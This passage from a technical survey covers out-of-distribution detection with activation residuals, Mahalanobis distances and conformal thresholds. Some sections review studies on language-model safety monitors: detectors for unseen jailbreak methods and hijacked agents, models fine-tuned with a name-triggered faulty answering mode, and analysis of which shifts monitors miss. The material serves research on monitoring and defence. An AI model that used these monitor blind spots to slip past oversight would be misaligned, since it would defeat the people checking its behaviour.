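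Conformal calibration does not guarantee that a score can detect unfamiliar inputs. If we replaced the manifold-deviation score with a random number, the p-values would still be valid, and a 1% threshold would flag 1% of familiar inputs and 1% of unfamiliar ones.

### An example with unseen jailbreaks

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used conformal p-values to detect when attackers switch to a new jailbreak method. The familiar inputs were prompts from known attack methods rather than harmless prompts. The study covered eleven attack methods and four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It held out one method at a time, which gave 330 combinations of dataset, model, held-out method and random seed.

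Their main detector, Persist-3, works in four steps.

1. Project each prompt's activation onto at most 32 principal components, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of each known method within that subspace.
2. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value, using calibration prompts from the same method.
3. For each known method, average −ln p over the last ten prompts, then keep the smallest of these averages.
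4. Raise an alarm if this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Step 3 takes the smallest average because a prompt from one known method usually looks unusual when compared with the others. The stream is suspicious only if it fits none of the known methods.

In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts, and any switch of method came at prompt 501. Qian and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only known methods, allowing alarms in at most 1% of validation streams with no switch and at most 5% of those that switched between known methods. In testing, Persist-3 raised no alarms in the 1,835 streams without a switch, and it raised alarms in 0.6% of the streams that switched between known methods. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, also with no alarms in the 1,835 streams without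 a switch.

The detector kept false alarms rare but missed more than half of the streams from held-out methods. It tended to detect a held-out method more often the further that method's evidence lay above the threshold for the most similar known method (correlation 0.98 across the eleven methods).

This study's score measures distance inside a subspace, so it is not a manifold-deviation score. Qian and colleagues point out that it can miss changes confined to the discarded directions, however well it is calibrated. A residual would detect those changes, and the same p-value formula would apply.

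### When anomalies are rare

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous and that a detector catches 90% of anomalies while flagging 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs then include 100 anomalies, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs, about 0.9%, are anomalous.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, gives the general formula. If π is the share of anomalous inputs, T the share of anomalies caught and F the share of normal inputs flagged,

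precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this formula with T = 90% and two false-alarm rates.

| Share of anomalous inputs | Precision at F = 1% | Precision at F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47.4% |

Test sets often contain about as many anomalies as normal inputs, or more, which inflates precision. In the agent study above, 144 of the 165 runs were failures, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms.

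A detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its flags are false alarms. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so it stays the same however rare anomalies are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* notes. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that flag too many inputs to be usable. If the scores of anomalies and normal inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector with 0.9% precision, which catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate, would have a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.995.

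Real detectors tend to do worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only about 0.4% of its alerts would be true. The mix of normal runs mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of normal traffic may not hold for another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable signals had an AUROC of 0.957 on one benchmark, but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold certified for a 5% false-alarm rate.

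In the example with 1 anomaly in 10,000 inputs, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies would have to lower its false-alarm rate to 0.009% for half of its flags to be right. A conformal p-value that small requires more than 11,000 calibration inputs.

### Many tokens, layers and prompts

Testing every token at every layer separately makes false alarms more likely. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per token raises an average of five false alarms in an ordinary 500-token answer. If false alarms were independent, 99.3% of such answers would contain at least one, and testing a single token at 32 layers, with a 1% rate at each layer, would produce at least one 27.5% of the time. In practice, scores at neighbouring tokens and layers are correlated, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer answers, but the average is still five per answer.

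One remedy is to divide the allowed false alarms among the tests. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) does this for vehicle transmissions at Ford, giving each of the five phases of a test its own control chart with the same error rate. This is manageable for five tests but requires much more calibration data for 500. With one test per token, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per 500-token answer would mean 0.002% per token, and a conformal p-value that small requires at least 49,999 calibration scores. These scores could not all come from a few hundred answers, because tokens from the same answer are not independent.

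It is usually better to compute one number per answer, such as the highest score of any token at any layer, and calibrate it on held-out answers. A thousand answers are then enough for a 1% rate, and the calibration automatically accounts for the correlations. Long answers have more chances to produce a high maximum, so the held-out answers should be similar in length to the new ones.

False alarms also accumulate as a stream gets longer, because the conformal guarantee covers a single input, not a whole stream. In a follow-up test, Qian and colleagues kept each detector's threshold fixed and varied the length of streams that contained only one known method. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0.05% at 40 prompts to 0.3% at 200 and 1.0% at 1,000. For the variant that accumulates evidence, it rose from 0 to 3.5% and then 14.8% at the same lengths. A stream's false-alarm rate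 is therefore meaningful only for a stated length.

Combining the p-values of many inputs creates another problem, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new input looks slightly more unusual than it is. Bates and colleagues show that this raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a nominal rate of 5% is really 20.5%.

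Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average over calibration sets, this keeps the expected share of flags that are false to at most q, even when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. But flagging 100 inputs out of a million with q = 10% requires all 100 to have p-values of at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

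## How well do these scores detect unfamiliar inputs?

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms, but detection also depends on how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Most of the evidence on residual scores comes from image classifiers. In language models, researchers have mostly tested other scores, either the angle between an activation and a fixed direction or a distance that uses all d dimensions. Good results for those scores do not show that residual scores would work equally well.

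### The residual alone and combined with logits

The best-known comparison is still the one that Wang and colleagues published with ViM in 2022. They took ImageNet as the familiar population and fitted the subspace to individual training images, not to class means. Their OOD images came from four collections:

- OpenImage-O: 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers checked one by one.
- Textures: images of surfaces and patterns.
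- iNaturalist: photographs of living species.
- ImageNet-O: photographs selected because they fool OOD detectors.

The table gives AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small learned filters). The energy score uses only the logits. The residual score is ‖e‖, and the Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class mean in the full activation space.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
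|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Textures | 0.811 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| iNaturalist | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.636 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Average | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.909 |

The residual alone works very well on Textures but is the weakest of the four scores on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. This fits the average residual lengths, which are 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that telling unfamiliar species from familiar ones requires information about which class an image resembles, which the residual lacks.

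The residual has a higher average than energy only because of Textures and ImageNet-O. Wang and colleagues warn that it is easy to do well on a collection with a narrow topic, such as Textures. ImageNet-O contains images chosen to defeat detectors, which may well hurt scores based on the classifier's output more than other scores. On more varied images, the residual's advantage over energy could be smaller than the averages suggest, or absent.

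ViM, which combines the residual with the energy score, beat both of its components on all four collections. The two components evidently detect different images. ViM's average FPR95 was 41%, compared with 56% for the residual and 80% for energy, so it still missed about two in five OOD images.

The next table shows AUROC for each of the study's six classifiers, averaged over the four collections. ViT, Swin and DeiT are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The other three are convolutional networks.

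| Classifier | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.909 |
| RepVGG | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.711 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| ViT | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.728 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.853 |

The residual performed better than energy on five of the six classifiers, but worse than the Mahalanobis distance on five. ViM performed best on all six, though its lead over Mahalanobis was below 0.01 on three. On those three, ViM's main practical advantage is that it needs no class labels and takes less compute.

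A score with a higher AUROC did not always have a lower false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). On DeiT, the residual had a higher AUROC than the classifier's largest softmax probability (0.842 compared with 0.795), but also a higher FPR95 (74% compared with 66%).

It makes sense that the residual and the Mahalanobis distance perform similarly. Let c be the centred activation, u_j the j-th principal direction of the familiar activations, and λ_j the variance along it. With a single mean for all the data, the two squared scores are

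Mahalanobis: Σ (u_jᵀc)² / λ_j, over all j

Residual: Σ (u_jᵀc)², over j > r.

The Mahalanobis distance counts every direction and gives the most weight to those in which familiar activations vary least. The residual ignores the r directions with the most variance and weights the rest equally. Both therefore respond mostly to movement in directions in which familiar activations vary little. *MaRS* (2026) combines the two by computing a Mahalanobis distance within the residual directions only.

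### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

*Revisit PCA based Technique for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) argues that the plain residual, the reconstruction error of conventional PCA, does not help with OOD detection, and proposes a normalised version. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, in tests on four collections of OOD photographs, adding a normalised PCA error to the energy score raised average AUROC from 0.849 to 0.872, while its own non-linear version reached 0.897. As with ViM, these results are for a combination, not for the residual alone.

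Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a much broader comparison of 22 scores, including ViM, its residual term, the normalised PCA error and its kernel version. For their main classifiers, they trained VGG-13 convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, or TinyImageNet. The OOD images showed digits, textures, rooms and other scenes.

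They used CLIP embeddings to sort the OOD collections into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar images. They then ranked the scores by how many OOD images are accepted as the threshold loosens, a measure related but not identical to AUROC. For each comparison, they listed the best score and any others that a statistical test could not distinguish from it. The table shows which scores appeared most often in these lists.

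| OOD group | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy and the largest logit | no clear leader, but normalised PCA error and ViM appear |
| Mid | energy, and scores based on class means or decision boundaries | kernel PCA error |
| Far | scores based on class means, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours | the residual, ViM and one score based on the classifier's output |

Residual and reconstruction scores did well on the vision transformer but mostly not on VGG-13. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to neural collapse, which was much stronger in VGG-13. They measured collapse partly by the mismatch between each class's mean and the classifier's vector for that class, which was 0.03–0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85–1.27 for the transformers. The two classifiers also differ in pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

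A reference subspace built from group means needs strong collapse to work well, but other scores outperformed residuals when collapse was strong. Residuals did best when collapse was weak, though those residuals came from subspaces fitted to individual activations.

Projecting each activation onto a subspace for its predicted class, rather than a single global subspace, improved detection with the PCA error in all 32 paired comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. A global subspace has to cover the variation of every class, so it may contain directions that are normal for one class but unusual for another.

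They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new classifier from eight measurements of neural collapse, without any OOD data. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and used it to shortlist scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Its shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the strongest fixed choice did. But on fine-tuned vision transformers and 47 ImageNet classifiers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. On ImageNet, a Mahalanobis distance on activations rescaled to equal length came first most often, in 34% of cases.

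### Energy in the discarded directions

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, subtract a class mean from each activation and run PCA on the variation within classes, using one set of directions for all classes. They then discard the directions with the most variance and measure the activation's energy (squared length) in the rest. This is a residual score, but the discarded subspace is almost the opposite of one fitted to group means, because it captures how members of a class usually differ from each other and the class means are used only for centring.

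In the worked example from earlier sections, if only group three varies, the shared within-class subspace is the third axis. The familiar activation (0, 0, 3, 0) minus its group mean (0, 0, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 2, 0), which lies on that axis, so its residual is zero. The test input (2, 2, 2, 1) has a squared residual of 6 when centred on group one or two and 9 when centred on group three. This method therefore scores the test input higher whichever group it picks for that input, whereas the subspace fitted to the group means wrongly scored the familiar activation higher.

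Gul and colleagues add a second score that measures how well the class-centred residual aligns with the classifier's vector for that class. They report consistent improvements in AUROC and FPR95 over strong baselines on both convolutional networks and transformers. Their results support the view that low-variance directions contain useful evidence, but the improvements are for the two scores combined, and the second score requires a classifier with class vectors.

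Other recent image detectors also use more than the length of the residual. *CORE* (2026) compares the residual's direction with the usual direction for the predicted class and adds an energy score. *Activation Subspaces for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) splits activations according to the classifier's weights, then combines an energy score from the part that decides the class with a cosine similarity from the rest. Both methods can flag an input whose residual has an ordinary length but an unusual direction.

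### Alice, Bob and anomalous behaviour

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether activations can be used to detect when a language model switches to a different way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like Alice, but to use an unreliable rule of thumb, such as a faulty method of addition, when it mentioned a character like Bob.

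The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with either Alice-like or Bob-like names. A good detector should ignore the change in difficulty and flag the prompts with Bob-like names.

An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, and detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing which name was in the prompt. To make this harder, the group used 16 names of each kind and kept the names in the test set out of the reference set. Detection got worse on most datasets, in some cases much worse, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied on the names.

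The main scores in the study are full-space distances. They include the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the reference set and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely reference activations surround a new activation with how densely they surround its neighbours. The table shows average AUROC over the datasets. The method in the last row also had access to the unlabelled test inputs, so it could look for directions in which they vary more than the reference set does.

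| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Method with access to test inputs | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages combine very different results across subjects. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic datasets, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five, which is about chance. On some of those five, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But detection also failed on questions about city populations and text sentiment, where Llama had learned the quirk.

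Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor. The correlation was 0.99 with a detector that counts how many features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) are active for the first time. The separation between the Alice and Bob activations mattered more. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between their averages by the total variance, and found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. They did not test a residual score, but it uses the same activations and would probably have trouble with the same datasets.

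EleutherAI ran one test relevant to residuals. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 when it used all directions, but 0.796 when it used just the top principal components. Leaving out the directions with j > r in the formulas above therefore removed part of the signal. A residual would keep exactly those directions, so this result is encouraging, but it does not show how well those directions work alone or without the Mahalanobis weights.

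### The angle to one direction

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses a much simpler reference to detect harmful prompts. Its method, LatentBiopsy, runs 200 harmless prompts through a model and finds the first principal direction of their last-token activations at one layer. For a new prompt, it measures the angle θ between the activation and this direction. The score rises as θ moves further above or below the average for harmless prompts.

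The tests covered two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each in a base version, a chat version and a version with its ability to refuse requests removed. The OOD inputs were 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 for the six versions against 520 other harmless prompts. It was 1.000 for all six against 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive.

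Two details weaken these figures. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same prompts used for the final results, although AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. More importantly, the harmful prompts were unusually alike, with a standard deviation in their angles of 0.03–0.05 radians, compared with 0.18–0.27 for harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer's preferred explanation is that AdvBench requests share a narrow template, which gives them nearly the same last-token activation. The detector may therefore have been responding to the template instead of the harm. The paper describes a test on more varied harmful prompts as the key open experiment.

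A simpler score, the cosine distance to the average harmless activation, was slightly better than LatentBiopsy on two of the six versions and worse by 0.008 to 0.050 on the other four.

LatentBiopsy's results are not evidence for a residual score, even one that uses the same reference direction. Without centring, the relative residual from a line is sin² θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and the reference direction. This value is the same for θ and π − θ because a line extends both ways. In the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average angle was 1.82 radians for harmless prompts and 1.36 for harmful ones. These angles are on opposite sides of a right angle (1.57) and at similar distances from it, so sin² θ is about 0.95 at both averages.

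If the angles are normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, a residual from this line would have an AUROC of about 0.58, while the angle score reached 0.959. For the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same calculation gives about 0.74, while the angle score reached 0.964. A residual with a proper centre and more dimensions might do better, but it would need to be tested separately.

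### Unsafe responses in larger models

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report results for larger and more recent models. Their reference set had about 206,000 safe examples per model, including the safe portions of the evaluation datasets. The OOD inputs were hateful text, requests for harmful content, and a mixture of eight kinds of jailbreak attack. For each input, they recorded the activation at the last token of the model's own response.

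Their main baselines are full-space methods, including Mahalanobis distance from a single mean and a Gaussian mixture. The mixture describes the familiar activations as several overlapping clouds and gives a high score to activations that fit none of them.

One of their own methods does use a residual, but from a sparse autoencoder rather than a flat subspace. It sorts safe inputs into clusters and adapts an autoencoder to each cluster, restricting each autoencoder to a limited set of features. The score is the length of the part of the activation that the nearest cluster's autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The table compares the AUROC of these three scores with that of a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

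| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Autoencoder residual | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The autoencoder residual had little or no advantage over the Mahalanobis distance on the models with at least 8 billion parameters, except GPT-oss. The gap was larger at a practical threshold of 5% false alarms, where the residual caught an average of 62% of unsafe inputs across those five models and the Mahalanobis distance caught 48%. But the Gaussian mixture caught 61% without an autoencoder, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from describing familiar activations as several groups instead of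 one. The supervised probe caught 94%, so having examples of the unsafe inputs helped far more than the choice among the other scores.

Chen and colleagues also tested another of their methods, the distance to the nearest cluster centre using the most common autoencoder features. Its AUROC was 0.762–0.937 in the main test. They then added harmless inputs from two datasets not in the reference set, one of commonsense questions and one of ordinary requests for help. AUROC fell to 0.265–0.750 and was below 0.5 on three of the six models, where the new harmless inputs must often have scored as more unusual than the unsafe ones.

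Rescaling the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones as labelled examples, raised AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model. The same correction brought the autoencoder residual's AUROC to 0.976–0.990 and the Gaussian mixture's to 0.901–0.985. This is useful to anyone who can collect such examples, but the correction uses the same kinds of input as the test, so these results no longer measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs.

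*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark meant to measure how well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. It has seven test sets of conversations, each covering a different kind of model misbehavior. A common problem with such tests is that a monitor's training data may include similar failures, so MOOD comes with a restricted training set that excludes all seven. The paper's own guard models (classifiers that label conversations as safe or unsafe) and OOD detectors are trained only on this set.

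The failures may still occur in the underlying language models' pretraining data. The benchmark allows this on the assumption that models acquire most of their safety behaviour during post-training. Its design is important for manifold-deviation scores because it separates the reference set from the test failures. Researchers could fit a residual score to the restricted training set and compare it directly with a guard model trained on the same data.

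### Does the choice of score matter less in larger models?

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two very different detectors on 59 combinations of model and task. The models were frozen (not trained further), and the detectors used no class labels.

One detector measures an activation's Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small network on familiar activations to estimate the slope and curvature of their density near a given point, then computes the ratio of the squared slope to the curvature. This ratio is close to 1 for activations from a standard normal distribution in many dimensions. The detector flags activations whose ratio is unusual for familiar inputs. Neither detector measures a residual from a subspace.

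The table shows AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and three sizes of Qwen3. For DINOv3, the familiar images came from 200 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images came from two collections that are hard to tell apart from those classes. For Qwen3, the task on CLINC150 is to detect requests outside a known set of user intentions, and the task on SST is to detect text that is not from a collection of film reviews.

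| Model and test | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small, ImageNet | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3 base, ImageNet | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| DINOv3 large, ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, CLINC150 | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 4B, CLINC150 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, SST | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.175 |
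| Qwen3 1.7B, SST | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 4B, SST | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |

On ImageNet and SST, the gap between the two detectors nearly disappears in the largest model. On CLINC150 there was hardly any gap to begin with. The convergence on ImageNet is more convincing than on SST, because an AUROC of 0.88 leaves plenty of room for one detector to score higher, while both were already close to the maximum on SST.

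Barkley and colleagues conclude that once models are large enough, the quality of the activations matters more than the choice of detector. This is plausible for the two detectors they tested, which use every direction of the activation and learn how activations vary across familiar inputs. It may not hold for a score that measures the residual from a subspace fitted to a few group means, because such a subspace discards information that a larger model would not restore. They also tested no language model larger than 4 billion parameters.

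The results for larger models in Chen and colleagues' study only partly fit this conclusion. All three scores that don't use labels did considerably better on the other models than on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the Mahalanobis distance was still 0.08 below the Gaussian mixture on GPT-oss (20 billion parameters), and 0.04 above it on Gemma 4 (26 billion).

The kind of anomaly also matters. Barkley and colleagues tested inputs about other subjects or from other sources, which change much of what a model computes. In the quirky-model study, the questions were on the same subjects and only the model's way of answering changed. Detection in that study was worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral, although Llama is the more capable model. Two models of similar size are too few to establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that subtle changes in behaviour will also become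 easier to detect as models improve.

### Residuals against simpler scores

For image classifiers, there is good evidence that adding a residual improves a detector based on logits. There is less reason to choose a residual over a Mahalanobis distance for accuracy alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance was usually a little more accurate, but it needed class labels and more computation. A residual makes more sense where labels are missing, or where there are too few familiar inputs to estimate the variance in every direction.

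None of these studies tests a residual from a flat subspace in language models. The closest results come from EleutherAI, which lost accuracy when it left out the weaker principal components, and from Chen and colleagues, who used an autoencoder residual. Neither result shows that a linear residual would work better than a full-space distance.

None of these studies, on images or text, fits the subspace to mean activations. The closest method is GradPCA, in which Seleznova and colleagues use class means of gradients. The case for building a subspace from mean activations therefore rests on geometric arguments and the small amount of computation it needs, not on measured detection rates.

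A direct test would take little compute. It would use one set of activations to compare four scores on the same held-out inputs: the residual from the group means, the residual from PCA on individual activations at the same rank, the distance to the nearest group mean, and the Mahalanobis distance. If the residual from the group means did no better than the distance to the nearest mean, which uses the same averages, the subspace would not have improved detection.

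## Which unfamiliar inputs does the score miss?

The score misses an unfamiliar input when the input's residual is no larger than those of familiar inputs. This can happen when someone chooses an input to look normal to a detector, but it also happens with ordinary inputs, for several reasons.

### Shifts inside the reference subspace

The score measures only departure from the reference subspace, so it misses unfamiliar inputs whose activations move far from the reference data but stay within that subspace. In the numerical example with three groups, the subspace is the plane of points (x, y, 1, 0). The activation (101, −99, 1, 0) lies in this plane, so its residual is zero, even though the activation is about 139 units from the nearest group mean and the means are at most 4.2 units apart.

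Real shifts can also lie mostly in directions along which familiar activations already vary. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by trial and error to play a simple platform game from images, keeping the game's appearance fixed. They then changed the background and measured the resulting shift in the average activation. The ten leading principal components of the training activations accounted for 87.5% of the shift's squared length. In separate tests, the share was 96.1% when they added objects resembling the agent and 85.2% when they changed the agent's own appearance.

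A reference subspace with those ten components would leave 12.5% of the squared shift in the residual, or about 35% of the shift's length. Zelezetsky and colleagues did not test an OOD detector, so we don't know whether one would miss the new backgrounds. The answer depends on how long the residuals of familiar inputs are. If the shift is 10 units long, about 3.5 units of it remain in the residual. This is easy to detect if familiar residuals are about 1 unit long, but if they are 20 units long, a perpendicular shift of 3.5 lengthens them only to about 20.3.

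The 87.5% figure may be a little too high. The training activations came from many game states, but the activations for new backgrounds came from a single fixed state. Part of the measured shift may therefore reflect the choice of state, and differences between states would lie mostly along the leading training components. However, the ten leading components also held most of the shift in five games from Procgen, a collection with more varied visuals.

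Some changes did move activations out of the subspace, including inverting the colours and combining all three changes. A residual score is more likely to detect these.

The shifts inside the subspace appear to affect what the agent does. When Zelezetsky and colleagues added random noise along the leading components during training, the agent's average return under changed visuals rose by up to 20%. Noise of equal strength in all directions lowered the return. A residual score could therefore miss some of the shifts that cause an agent to fail.

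The usual remedy is to add a second score for distance within the subspace, such as the Mahalanobis distance

D² = Σ (u_jᵀc)² / λ_j, over j ≤ r.

This is the earlier formula limited to the r directions of the subspace. In the example, the group means have variances of 3 and 1 along the two directions. D is about 82 for (101, −99, 1, 0) and 1.4 for each group mean. A detector can raise an alarm if either the residual or D exceeds its threshold, and split the allowed false alarms between the two.

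### When the Mahalanobis distance fails too

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the usual spread in each direction, so it can miss a shift along a direction in which familiar activations vary a lot. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a case in medical images. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions without pen marks, then tested whether 40 detectors would flag photographs that had them. A Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

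This is surprising, since black ink looks less like anything in the training images. A test on chest X-rays suggests that the effect depends on what the classifier has learned to look at. One classifier had to judge the heart, which was bright in its training images, and the detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to find.

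They then measured how well each principal component of the skin classifier's activations separated ink that resembled the lesions from ink that did not. Components along which familiar inputs vary more tended to separate the two better (a rank correlation of 0.47). Colour differences thus lie partly along directions to which the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. A residual score ignores these directions completely if the reference subspace contains them.

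The table shows AUROC for ink marks on photographs of pills and metal nuts, where "similar" means close in colour to the object.

| Score | Pills, similar | Pills, different | Nuts, similar | Nuts, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.861 | 0.690 | 0.783 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.698 | 0.583 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.933 | 0.862 | 0.710 | 0.369 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.453 |

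The residual did worse on ink of a different colour, as expected, but the Mahalanobis distance did no better than the residual in any column, so adding it would probably not have helped much here. These figures are rough because there were only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink, and each method used whichever settings worked best.

Anthony and colleagues reduced the effect by finding the five components that best separated the artefact colours and removing them from every activation. They chose the components using photographs with colour charts and tested the removal on photographs with ink, where the gap narrowed for several detectors. This method requires labelled OOD examples, and it can't change a residual score whose reference subspace already contains the five components, because the residual already excludes them. Randomly changing colours during training needs no OOD examples, but its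 effects were inconsistent.

### Signals that training erases

No score can detect a difference that the activations do not contain. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe one way this difference can be lost, which they call domain-sensitivity collapse. A classifier trained on a single domain, or kind of image, compresses its activations into the subspace that separates its classes. This shrinks the activations along the directions that would reveal another domain, for both familiar and OOD inputs.

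A linear network illustrates this. Each input is x = ya + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is a fixed vector and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes the activation z = Ax and predicts y from it, and training penalises large entries in A. Responding to directions perpendicular to a would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best A ignores those directions. If an OOD input differs from a familiar one by a vector δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the two inputs have the same activation.

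Real networks seldom erase a difference this completely. The general theory assumes only that familiar and OOD activations both have an average squared residual of at most τ² outside the class subspace. Let P be the projection onto that subspace. For any two centred activations g and h,

‖g − h‖² − ‖P(g − h)‖² = ‖(I − P)(g − h)‖² ≤ 2‖(I − P)g‖² + 2‖(I − P)h‖²,

and the right-hand side averages at most 4τ². With τ = 0.1, everything outside the class subspace contributes at most 0.04 to the average squared distance. If OOD activations also resemble familiar ones inside the subspace, a nearest-neighbour detector has very little to go on. (The paper states its theorem for plain distances, but the proof supports the 4τ² term only for squared ones.)

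Yang, Kar and colleagues extend the argument to logits and to the Mahalanobis distance. The theory limits how far apart the scores can be, but a small difference can still be easy to detect because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar input has a residual of 0.01 and every OOD input has one of 0.02, the AUROC is 1. The Mahalanobis distance can also magnify small differences. The bound on its contribution from outside the class subspace is of order τ²/λ, where λ is a constant added to the variances to keep the division stable. With τ² = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the bound is of order 100.

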